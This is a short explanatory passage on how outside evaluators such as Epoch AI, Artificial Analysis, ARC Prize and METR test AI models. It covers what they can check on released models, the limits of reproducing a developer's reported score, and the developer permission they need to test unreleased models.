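Outside evaluators such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can test a released model through its public interface without the developer's consent, and their main sanction is to publish a different score. The ARC Prize Foundation did this for GPT-6 Astra, with a score far below the one from OpenAI's own harness. But evaluators get transcripts only of their own runs, so they can show that a developer's score is hard to reproduce without being able to tell which of the developer's passes were false. To test an unreleased model, they need the developer's permission, and the developer can set terms, as OpenAI did for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.
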